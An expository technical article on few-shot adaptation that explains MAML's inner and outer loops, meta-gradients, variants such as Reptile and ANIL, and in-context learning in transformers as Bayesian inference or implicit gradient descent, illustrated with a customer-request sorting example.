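# Fast adaptation by model-agnostic meta-learning and in-context learning, and how it fails

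## Learning a task from a few examples

Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning a new task from a few examples. Two ways to do this are model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) and in-context learning. MAML trains a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, on many tasks until a few small updates are enough to adapt the network to a new one. In-context learning keeps the weights fixed. The user includes the examples in the input to a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, and the model continues the pattern. Both methods are fast because of earlier training on other tasks, and both can fail because a few examples seldom specify a task completely.

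Suppose a firm wants a software agent to sort customer requests into three categories, following the firm's own habits about what belongs where. It gives the agent five requests that a clerk has already sorted, and the agent must then sort all new ones. *Ticket routing*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, contains a working version of this task. Its categories are "Order Tracking", "Refund/Exchange" and a mixed one named "Support, Feedback, Complaint", and its prompt (the text that the model receives) includes nine sorted requests. In one, a customer praises the installer of a new internet line and asks where to send a good review. In another, a customer is angry about pop-up advertisements and wants someone to look up an address on file. Both go into the mixed category. A different firm might send the address query to its accounts team, so somebody has to show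 the model how a particular firm sorts its requests.

### Why five examples are too few on their own

The firm's engineers could take a network with random weights and adjust them until it sorts the five requests correctly, but the result would be nearly useless. Many different settings of the weights would sort all five correctly but give different answers for a sixth. If only the two refund requests happen to mention a Saturday, a network that treats "Saturday" as the sign of a refund can still sort all five correctly.

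A rule that sorts only half of all requests correctly still has a 1 in 32 chance of sorting five random ones correctly. Among a thousand such rules, about 31 on average will get all five right, and a neural network can represent far more than a thousand rules.

The survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019) uses learning theory to explain the core issue of few-shot learning. The expected risk R(h) of a rule h is its average error over all the cases it could be applied to. Nobody can compute this, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average error on the available examples. When there are plenty of examples, the two risks are close, so the rule with the lowest empirical risk is nearly the best one available. They may be far apart with only five examples, in which case the chosen rule overfits, doing well on those five and badly elsewhere.

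If the firm can't supply more examples, the system must start with fewer candidate rules or a strong preference among them. Practice on similar tasks can give it either one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with animal photographs. With ten pictures per species, eight of them for training, an ordinary network cannot learn to tell cats from horses. But this task has much in common with telling dogs from cats, since both involve finding the animal in the picture and then comparing noses, ears and silhouettes. A system that has practised on many pairs of species has already learned most of what it needs to tell cats from horses.

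Training on related tasks does not automatically help a model learn a new one. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, which introduced MAML, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) pretrained a small network in the ordinary way on many sine waves with different amplitudes and phases. When they then trained it on five points from a new wave, it overfitted badly. The pretraining waves had given contradictory outputs for the same input, so the network had not learned a usable representation of a sine wave. After MAML training on the same family of waves, the network could fit a new wave from five points, even predicting the curve in a half of the input range where it had seen no points. This is a toy problem and, by construction, a hard one for ordinary pretraining. The text that language models train on usually contains clues to the task, so the result is weak evidence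 about fine-tuning them.

### Tasks, support sets and query sets

Formally, a task is a source of examples together with a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. Finn and colleagues also include a rule for how one situation follows another and a length in steps. These matter for a robot or a game-playing agent but aren't needed when each request stands alone.

The task distribution is the population of tasks that the training tasks, and ideally the later ones, come from. Here it might be request sorting at thousands of firms, each with its own categories and habits. However, the next firm may not resemble the ones in the training data.

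Each task has a support set, the few labelled examples from which the model adapts, and a query set, separate examples used to test the adapted model. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, call the pair an episode. For classification, the size of the support set is given as N-way K-shot, meaning N classes with K labelled examples of each, or NK examples in all. Omniglot, a standard collection for such tests, has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A 5-way 1-shot task on it gives the model one drawing of each of five characters and tests whether it can match new drawings to the right character. Finn and colleagues built training tasks from 1,200 of the characters and kept the rest for testing, so every test task used characters that were not in the training tasks.

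Meta-training is training over many tasks so that the model becomes good at learning new ones. It uses two loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task using that task's support set. The outer loop is slower and improves the result of the inner loop across tasks. For the request sorter, one turn of the outer loop would start by picking a firm from the training pool. The model adapts to five of that firm's sorted requests and then sorts some of its other requests. The outer loop compares those answers with the clerk's and shifts the starting weights slightly in the direction that would have made the adaptation work better.

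The requests in the query set have to be different from the five in the support set. A model that only stored the five examples and looked up the answers would score perfectly on them without having learned anything about a sixth. An outer loop that scored the model on its support set would push the weights towards this kind of storage. MAML's outer loop instead trains on the error on the query set, which favours adaptation that carries over to new requests.

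The same reasoning applies to whole firms. Once the outer loop has used a firm's query set, that firm is part of the training data, so a fair final test needs firms that played no part in meta-training, each with its own support and query sets. A business that only writes prompts still needs to keep its test requests separate from the examples in the prompt. Anthropic suggests a threshold such as 95% accuracy over 100 test requests, but reaching it means little if those 100 include the nine requests from the prompt.

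An example can serve as both a query and a support example if the model predicts its label before seeing it. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues meta-trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, on sequences of labelled images. They scored the model's guess for each image before the label appeared in the sequence. Each image was first a query and then, once its label was visible, part of the support set for later images.

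### One form for both methods

An adapting model takes in a query x and a support set D and returns a prediction, whatever happens inside it. Write this as g(x, D). Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, set out the alternatives side by side in nearly this notation:

MAML: g(x, D) = f(x; θ′), where θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, D)

In-context learning: g(x, D) = f(D, x; θ)

Here f is the network, θ its weights, and L(θ, D) its average loss on the support set D. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. MAML takes a step of size α in the opposite direction, and the network then uses the new weights θ′ to answer the query x without D. In-context learning feeds D and x into the network together. The weights never change, so every query's input must include the examples. Finn and Levine wrote the second formula for recurrent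 networks, which read a sequence item by item, but it also describes a language model with examples in its prompt.

Fine-tuning, the further gradient training of a pretrained model, uses the same kind of update as MAML but usually takes many more steps. Unlike ordinary pretraining, MAML's outer loop chooses θ so that this update will work well. Developers today mostly change a language model's weights by fine-tuning without MAML, so findings about MAML do not automatically apply to those models.

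Kirsch and colleagues count a function of this form as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as D grows. We can test this without looking inside the model by adding examples and checking whether accuracy on the query set rises.

Finn and Levine proved that, for a deep enough network and standard loss functions, a single gradient step can approximate any function of the support set and the query that does not depend on the order of the examples. A gradient step is therefore less limited than it may seem compared with a network that can process D in any way. The restriction on order matters in practice because a network that reads five examples in sequence may answer differently after a shuffle, whereas a gradient averaged over them stays the same. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

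In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write adaptation as a map from a context c to parameters θ(c), followed by a prediction f(x; θ(c)). This scheme covers these two methods and also older statistical models whose coefficients vary with, say, a patient's age. They also prove that explicitly adjusting parameters and adapting implicitly inside a network can amount to the same calculation. The proof assumes squared loss and linear prediction from fixed features, a much simpler setting than a working language model.

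To measure how much the earlier tasks contribute, *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) compares a meta-trained model with the best possible learner that sees only the new task's examples and the best possible learner that also knows the representation all the tasks share. If the model beats the first learner, it must have learned something useful from the earlier tasks. The gap between the two learners is the most it could gain from knowing the shared representation.

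### From learning to learn to prompting

The idea of learning to learn is older than deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a version of it in his 1987 thesis. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to have a computer find the rule by which a network changes its connections. Until then, people had written such rules by hand. In 1998, Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt published a book of work on the subject, *Learning to Learn*.

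Larger datasets and faster computers revived the field in the 2010s. In 2016 several groups trained recurrent networks to read a new task's examples one at a time. RL², by Yan Duan and colleagues, did this for reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a reward instead of a correct answer. The networks adapted by changing their internal state while their weights stayed fixed, which is essentially what is now called in-context learning.

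MAML followed in 2017, returning to plain gradient descent for the inner loop and learning only the starting weights, so it needed no special kind of network. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, Finn and colleagues reached 89.7% accuracy with a network that lacked the convolutional layers usual for images, compared with 82.8% for an earlier recurrent learner with an added memory. The two groups may have split the characters differently, so the gap is approximate.

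OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At the time, fine-tuning a language model for one task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and put demonstrations, or worked examples of the task, into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. Their K counts all the demonstrations together, so nine sorted requests are 9-shot in this usage and, if they divide evenly among three categories, 3-way 3-shot in the older one. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA dataset, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. GPT-3 still struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and of logical inference between sentences.

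Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses that description. The parallel is inexact because MAML's outer loop optimises adaptation directly, using tasks that people have divided into support and query sets, while GPT-3's pretraining optimised only the prediction of the next piece of text. Its practice tasks were whatever repeated patterns the text happened to contain. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

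Prompting, which here includes plain instructions with or without demonstrations, has since become the usual way to adapt an agent. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents between April and November 2025. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used reinforcement learning. Teams preferred not to train weights because it takes a lot of work and a new version of the underlying model can force them to repeat it. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own contacts, and most teams were in the Americas, so 14 in 20 is a poor estimate for the whole industry.

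Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a few well-made examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of a model's output. An older Anthropic page, *multishot prompting*, recommends three to five examples, varied enough that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns.

Picking up such a pattern is support-set overfitting, in which the model fits noise or coincidences in the few examples that do not hold for the task, like the Saturday rule. The opposite failure is task memorization, in which the model solves its training tasks from the weights alone and ignores the support set. A new firm's five sorted requests then make little or no difference to its answers. Yin, Tucker and colleagues found this failure in MAML and other meta-trained networks in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019).

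## How MAML trains a model to adapt by gradient descent

MAML learns only the starting weights θ, and gradient descent on the support set does the rest.

For the request sorter, with one inner step per task, the algorithm of Finn and colleagues goes like this:

1. Set the weights θ at random.
2. Sample a batch of tasks, say four firms.
3. For each firm, compute the loss L on its support set S and take one gradient step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, S). The user picks the inner step size α. Every firm's step starts from the same θ.
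4. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on that firm's query set Q, written L(θ′, Q).
5. Add up the four query losses and find the meta-gradient, which is the rate at which this sum changes as θ changes.
6. Move θ against the meta-gradient by an outer step of size β. Discard the adapted weights and return to step 2.

Finn and colleagues ran this loop 60,000 times for image classification. After meta-training, adapting to a new firm takes only step 3. The model is a normal network, so the user can also adapt it with more examples or more gradient steps than it had in training.

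In reinforcement learning, the agent has to produce its own data. It acts with the weights θ to collect a support set, adapts them to θ′, and then acts with θ′ to collect the query set. Each additional inner step needs new trials.

### Differentiating through the inner step

Step 5 takes the most work. The query loss depends on θ only through the adapted weights θ′, so by the chain rule the meta-gradient for one task is

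(dθ′/dθ) ∇L(θ′, Q)

The right-hand part is an ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. The left-hand part describes how the adapted weights move when the starting weights move. Since θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, S), differentiating gives

dθ′/dθ = I − α∇²L(θ, S)

and the meta-gradient becomes

(I − α∇²L(θ, S)) ∇L(θ′, Q)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If we shift the start slightly and the step stays the same, the end point shifts by the same amount, which accounts for the I. But the step also changes because the gradient is slightly different at the new start, and the Hessian term accounts for this. With several inner steps, each step contributes one such factor, and *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives the meta-gradient from the product of these factors.

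A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but the software doesn't have to build the full matrix. It only has to compute the Hessian's product with one vector, which takes an extra backward pass through the network.

First-order MAML leaves out the Hessian term, so the whole factor becomes I and θ moves against ∇L(θ′, Q). In code, this means adapting to the support set, computing one more gradient on the query set, and applying that gradient to the original weights.

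### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight θ and each task has the loss ½(θ − a)², where a is the best value of θ for that task. There are two tasks, with a = 1 and a = 3. The weight starts at θ = 0, and the inner step size is α = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, each task's support and query losses are the same function.

| | Task a = 1 | Task a = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
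| Gradient at θ = 0 | −1 | −3 | |
| Adapted value θ′ | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Query loss at θ′ | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Gradient at θ′ (first-order MAML) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| The same times (1 − 0.5) (full MAML) | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |

The second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere, so the factor (I − α∇²L) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. We can check the meta-gradient of −1 by starting from 0.1 instead of 0. The adapted values become 0.55 and 1.55, and the summed query loss falls from 1.25 to about 1.15. This drop of about 0.1 for a shift of 0.1 matches the meta-gradient. The first-order version predicts a drop twice as large because it leaves out the factor of 0.5, which accounts for the adapted values moving only half as far as the starting value.

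With an outer step size of β = 0.1, full MAML moves θ to 0.1 and first-order MAML moves it to 0.2. After enough outer steps, both settle at 2, halfway between the tasks. The factor that first-order MAML omits is the same for both tasks here, so omitting it only changes how quickly θ converges.

### How MAML differs from joint training

Joint training minimises the average loss over all the tasks, with no inner step. In the example above, it would also settle at 2, so MAML would have no advantage. The two methods give different results when the model learns some tasks more slowly than others.

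Each task now has loss ½c(θ − a)², where c is its curvature and a is the best value of θ. One inner step multiplies the distance from θ to a by 1 − αc. With α = 0.5, one step closes half of the gap for the task at a = 1, which has c = 1, but only a tenth for the task at a = 3, which has c = 0.2.

Joint training settles at the average of the two best values weighted by c, which is (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 1.33. MAML minimises the loss after the step, which is ½c(1 − αc)²(θ − a)². This changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.162, so MAML settles at 1.79. That is closer to the best value for the task the model learns slowly, because the inner step can make up the extra distance on the fast task.

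MAML's starting point has a higher summed loss than the other starting point before adaptation (0.46 against 0.33), but a lower one after one step (0.20 against 0.24). First-order MAML settles between the two starting points, at 1.53, so it finds a slightly different start from the full method when tasks differ in curvature. Hoppmann and Scholz note that the first-order version has no guarantee of global convergence, which led to several later variants.

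Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai prove the general result for linear regression in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020). The covariance matrix Σ of a task's inputs replaces c. Given a large support set, joint training weights the tasks by Σ and MAML weights them by Σ(I − αΣ)². They call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it. MAML gains a lot over joint training only if the hard tasks have similar solutions that lie far from those of the easy tasks. In their model, joint training's excess error after adaptation is about 1 + R²/r times MAML's, where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups and r is the variance of the hard tasks' solutions. MAML would therefore help the request sorter most if the firms with unusual habits were unusual in much the same way.

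This formula requires many more support examples than the problem has dimensions, but few-shot learning uses only a few examples. With a small support set, noise in the inner gradient moves MAML's starting point back towards the easy tasks. Collins and colleagues point out that realistic data may have far fewer effective dimensions.

They also tested the idea on Omniglot, where easy tasks used characters from five different alphabets and hard tasks used five characters from the same alphabet. MAML reached 81.2% accuracy on the hard test tasks when the hard tasks came from five training and five test alphabets, and 95.4% when they came from one training and one test alphabet (Sanskrit and Bengali). Joint training stayed between 45% and 49% both times. On a set of small colour photographs, MAML's advantage on hard tasks mostly disappeared when hard tasks made up only 1% of training tasks.

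From how these tasks work, I would guess that the Omniglot gap is partly due to a weak baseline. The network's first output might stand for a dog in one task and an airplane in another, so joint training with a single output layer gets contradictory labels.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained a network in this way on miniImageNet, a standard set of object photographs. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, its features gave 26.5% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for a network with random weights, 39.7% for a single classifier trained on all the training classes, and 48.4% for MAML. Collins and colleagues cite several other studies in which features from such a classifier did as well as MAML's, so this simpler method is worth trying first.

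*Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two models that predict how neural activity responds to stimulation. Both had the same architecture and training data, but only the MAML model simulated the inner loop during training. It was more accurate for every size of calibration set, although joint pretraining already did much better than training on a single session.

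Nichol and colleagues give another account of what the inner loop adds. For a small step, the query loss after adaptation is approximately

L(θ, Q) − α g_S · g_Q

where g_S and g_Q are the gradients on the support and query sets at the starting weights. Minimising the first term is joint training. The second term rewards starting weights at which the two gradients point the same way, so that a step computed from five requests also helps with the others. First-order MAML keeps this second effect at half strength on average, because it still evaluates the query gradient after the inner step. This helps explain why it works at all.

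### The 2017 experiments

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on regression, reinforcement learning and image classification. In the regression test, they meta-trained a small network on sine waves, using ten points per wave and one inner gradient step. Given five points from a new wave, the network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten, so it kept improving well beyond the single step used in training. For a network with ordinary pretraining on the same waves, the error fell from 2.41 to 2.19 over the same steps.

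They also trained 500 separate networks on 500 waves and averaged their weights. Fine-tuning from this average gave an error of at least 2.71 after ten steps, so a good starting point is not simply the mean of the solutions to individual tasks.

One reinforcement learning test used a simulated two-dimensional cheetah that had to run forward or backward, depending on the task. Its average return was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. In another test, a point had to find a goal in a square, and its return rose from −40 to −12 after one step and to about −3 after two. On some tasks, ordinary pretraining did worse than starting from random weights.

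For 5-way miniImageNet, MAML adapted a network of four convolutional layers with five inner steps in training and ten in testing. It reached 48.70% accuracy in the 1-shot case and 63.11% in the 5-shot case, where guessing gives 20%. A fine-tuning baseline reached 28.86% and 49.79%. First-order MAML reached 48.07% and 63.15%, indistinguishable from the full method given margins of about one to two points. Finn and colleagues suggested that this is because networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, so most of their second derivatives are close to zero.

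These figures are now of historical interest because they come from very small networks. The two versions also don't score nearly the same on every task. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, full MAML scored 95.8% and the first-order version 89.4%.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The inner step size affects both how fast the model adapts and which start MAML learns. In the example with two curvatures, when the step size is near 0, the best start is about 1.33, as in joint training. With a step size of α = 1, a single step solves the fast task from any start, so the best start is 3, the slow task's optimum. More steps have a similar effect, and with five steps of size 0.5 the best start is 2.97.

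More steps also weaken the meta-gradient, because each step multiplies it by another factor of (1 − αc). For the fast task this factor is 0.5, so five steps multiply the meta-gradient by 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The adapted weight then hardly depends on where it started, and the outer loop gets little signal for improving the starting weight. In large networks, the long chain of factors can also make training unstable, and *GradMem* (2026) reports this problem with increased numbers of inner steps.

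Finn and colleagues used one step of size 0.4 for 5-way Omniglot and five steps of size 0.01 for miniImageNet. *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) supports using smaller steps when there are more of them, with the step size α shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/N for N steps. A practical way to choose α is to try several values on validation tasks not used in the outer loop.

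The outer loop can also learn the step sizes. *Meta-Learning for Data-Efficient Plant Growth Estimation via Vision Transformers and Fuzzy Clustering* (2026) describes two variants of MAML that do this. Meta-SGD learns a step size for each weight, and MAML++ learns one for each layer at each inner step. MAML++, introduced in *How to train your MAML* (2018), also addresses the instability by adding up the query losses after every inner step instead of using only the last one. This gives the early steps a direct training signal.

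Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, avoids differentiating through the steps. It samples a task, takes k ordinary gradient steps to reach new weights θ̃, and moves the start part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile is joint training when k = 1, but it differs when k is larger because the later gradients depend on the earlier steps. In the two-curvature example with α = 0.5, it settles at 1.33 for one step, 1.59 for five and close to 2 for a very large number. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile approaches a point close to the solutions of all the tasks, which fits these values.

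First-order MAML needs a separate query set, unlike Reptile. When Nichol and colleagues let the final batch of examples overlap with the earlier ones, first-order MAML's accuracy dropped, and no choice of outer step size restored it. This may be because an example's gradient contains little further information after a few steps on that example.

Implicit MAML is meant for longer adaptation. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, replace the fixed number of steps with a penalty for moving away from the start. The inner loop looks for the weights φ that minimise

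L(φ, S) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

A large λ keeps φ close to θ, and a small one lets the support set have more influence. At the minimum, the derivative of φ with respect to θ is

(I + (1/λ)∇²L(φ, S))⁻¹

This formula depends only on the inner loop's final parameters, so the computer does not need to store the intermediate steps, and memory use does not grow with their number. In the first worked example, λ = 1 gives the same adapted values (0.5 and 1.5) and the same meta-gradient factor (0.5) as one step of size 0.5. For real networks, Rajeswaran and colleagues approximate the inverse with a few steps of an iterative solver.

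They compared their results with published ones for the same type of network:

| Method | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.70% | 95.8% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 89.4% |
| Reptile | 49.97% | 89.43% |
| Implicit MAML, gradient descent | 48.96% | 94.46% |
| Implicit MAML, second-order inner solver | 49.30% | 96.18% |

The miniImageNet differences are mostly within the margins of error. The MAML and Reptile figures come from classifying all of a task's test images together, which lets the network's normalisation layers share statistics between the images. Without this sharing, Reptile's miniImageNet score falls to 47.07%. A request sorter that receives requests one at a time could not rely on the higher score.

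### Which layers need to adapt

MAML's inner loop can change every weight, but adapting to a new task may not require this. Raghu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for MAML's success. One is rapid learning, in which the starting weights allow large and useful changes throughout the network. The other is feature reuse, in which the starting network already computes features that suit the new task, and adaptation changes little besides the final layer, or head. The head has to change under either explanation, because its outputs stand for different classes in each task.

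To find out which explanation holds, they trained networks with MAML and then froze some layers during adaptation to new miniImageNet tasks. Freezing all four convolutional layers lowered 1-shot accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation on a scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. Both results favour feature reuse, though the two-point loss in the 5-shot case suggests that adapting the convolutional layers helps somewhat when there are more examples.

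Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop for everything except the head, in both training and testing, and called the result ANIL ("almost no inner loop"). ANIL reached 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tasks and beat MAML on 20-way Omniglot. They also discarded the head after training and labeled each query image by its similarity to the support images, which required no gradient steps and gave 48.0% and 62.2%. On these benchmarks, therefore, most of MAML's benefit comes from the features that the outer loop produces, and the inner loop matters more during meta-training than afterwards.

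It's less clear how far this applies elsewhere. The test classes in Omniglot and miniImageNet are similar in kind to the training classes, so one set of features can serve both. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a variant called BOIL, which reverses ANIL by freezing the head and adapting the earlier layers. BOIL does better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different domain. Outside image classification, it may not be obvious which layers hold the shared knowledge. *Meta-Learning for Physically-Constrained Neural System Identification* (2025) tests two options for models of physical systems, adapting the encoder or adapting the part that models the system's dynamics, because it was not clear in advance which to choose.

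A single set of starting weights also has to serve tasks that conflict. In *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning*, Baik, Hong and Lee (2019) measured the angle between each task's meta-gradient and the sum over all tasks. They found larger angles in the deeper layers, where features tend to be more specific to a task. They therefore shrink each layer's starting weights by a factor that a small additional network computes from the new task's gradients. This weakens the shared starting weights where they suit the task badly, and it improved on plain MAML in classification, regression and reinforcement learning.

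### Where researchers use MAML now

In 2025 and 2026, MAML appears mostly in research on specialised problems with many related tasks and little data for each. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (Babu, 2025) names computational chemistry, immunology and medical imaging as fields with too little data to train large general models. Babu found that MAML gave more general starting points when it trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights.

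*Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) uses full second-order MAML to outline the wall of a heart chamber in scans. It keeps memory use manageable by taking one inner step and adapting only the head and the last block before it. *Few-Shot Prediction for Pulsar Noise with Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2026) treats each radio frequency band as a task. *Meta-learning for cosmological emulation* (2025) applies first-order MAML to fast approximations of cosmological calculations, with a task for each distribution of galaxies by distance. Training was faster when both loops shared their optimiser's running averages of past gradients, but the researchers warn that this may not help when tasks differ a lot.

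MAML is also used to train robots and game-playing agents. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tests it on simulated manipulation tasks. In this area, a few trials give a very noisy inner gradient, and more trials take more time. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi, 2026) replaces the inner gradient step with a weight change computed from a written instruction. In a simulated world of rooms and objects, agents trained this way learned to finish tasks in fewer moves than agents trained with MAML or ANIL. This suggests that a clear task description can be a better guide than a few trials.

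Some researchers also apply MAML to language models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses it for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much a person would like them. Each user is a task, and a few of the user's stated preferences form the support set. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) adapts a small set of added weights to each task's support set and then updates a shared set from the query losses, much as first-order MAML does. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains a language model so that one gradient step on a text has the effect of putting that text in the prompt. Test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use, can have the same two loops, as in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) and *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026).

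All of these models were trained with an outer loop, so the evidence for feature reuse and the advice on step sizes may not apply to a language model fine-tuned without MAML.

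## How a model adapts to examples in its prompt

MAML's inner loop is an explicitly programmed gradient step. In-context learning has no such step, so any learning has to happen while the network computes its answer. Researchers study this computation in small transformers meta-trained on synthetic tasks, such as linear regression, and in language models pretrained on ordinary text. Neither kind of model uses MAML, and results from the small transformers don't always hold for language models.

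### From the prompt to the answer

Each of the nine demonstrations in the request sorter's prompt consists of a request, the word "Category" and a category name. The prompt ends with a new request and the word "Category". Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The network then uses the last layer's vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Ideally, most of the probability falls on the first token of the right category name.

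Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, three learned matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. (This query is unrelated to the query set.) The layer multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each earlier position to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the weighted average of the values to the current vector. Most layers have several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. The demonstrations can affect the answer only through these weighted averages.

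Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, measured attention in each layer of GPT2-XL, an older language model with 48 layers. Their prompts contained two labelled reviews and a third without a label. In the early layers, each label attended strongly to the text of its own review. In the middle and later layers, the last position in the prompt attended to the labels. In the request sorter, the label "Refund/Exchange" would first take in information from the request before it. The last position could then draw on the labels whose requests resemble the new one. These measurements average over all the heads in a layer and don't prove that the answer depends on this route.

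### Why pretraining teaches a model to learn from its prompt

Repeated patterns in pretraining text, such as a table of countries and capitals or a page of reviews with star ratings, serve as unplanned practice tasks. In each task, the earlier entries are the support set and the next entry is the query. A network that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the later ones better than one that treats each entry separately.

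Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, describe mathematically how a model adapts to examples in its prompt. If each training sequence is generated by a hidden task drawn from some distribution, the predictor with the lowest average loss is Bayesian. It averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the tokens so far. A large enough network with enough data would therefore approach Bayesian inference just by getting better at predicting the next token.

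Aswadi and colleagues tested this with sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence had its own frequency of ones, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the ideal probability that the next symbol is a one is (5 + 1)/(32 + 2), or about 18%. They had a trained transformer continue this prompt many times and recorded the frequency of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these frequencies closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. When the prompt was empty, the frequencies followed the uniform distribution used in training.

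In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that the important property of real documents is long-range coherence. The sentences of a document share a topic or style, and a model has to infer what they share to predict them. Demonstrations in a prompt similarly share a task. On a small synthetic dataset with long-range coherence, both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned from examples in their prompts without being explicitly trained to do so.

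This explains why pretraining should produce in-context learning, but not what the network computes when it learns this way. Researchers have described that computation as gradient descent inside the attention layers and as Bayesian inference about the task, and have attributed it to particular attention heads.

### Attention as gradient descent

Take a linear model that predicts w·x for an input x, and measure its error on the demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ) by

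L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 it equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one gradient step of size α gives w′ = α Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w′·x = α Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Its output at the last position is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. With suitable matrices, demonstration i has the key xᵢ and the value αyᵢ, and the last position has the query x. The output is then Σ αyᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the same prediction. The layer computes it without storing w′, by adding up the demonstrations' labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one.

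With few examples, one step of gradient descent can give the wrong prediction. Suppose each customer request is described by two numbers. The first is 1 if the customer wants money back and the second is 1 if the request mentions a Saturday; otherwise each is 0. The label is +1 for a refund request and −1 for anything else. The prompt has two refund requests that mention a Saturday, each with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, and one question about a Saturday delivery, with x = (0, 1) and y = −1. One step gives w′ = α(2, 1), so the prediction for another question about a Saturday delivery is +α, which has the wrong sign. The weights that fit all three examples are (2, −1), and gradient descent needs several steps to approach them. With α = 0.2, the prediction first gets the right sign at the fourth step.

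A transformer can take several gradient steps by stacking layers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave a more general form of the construction above and tested whether training produces it. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples each. The layer had the same loss as one gradient step, even on inputs scaled differently from those in training, and its weights matched the construction. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that a single linear attention layer cannot do better than one gradient step.

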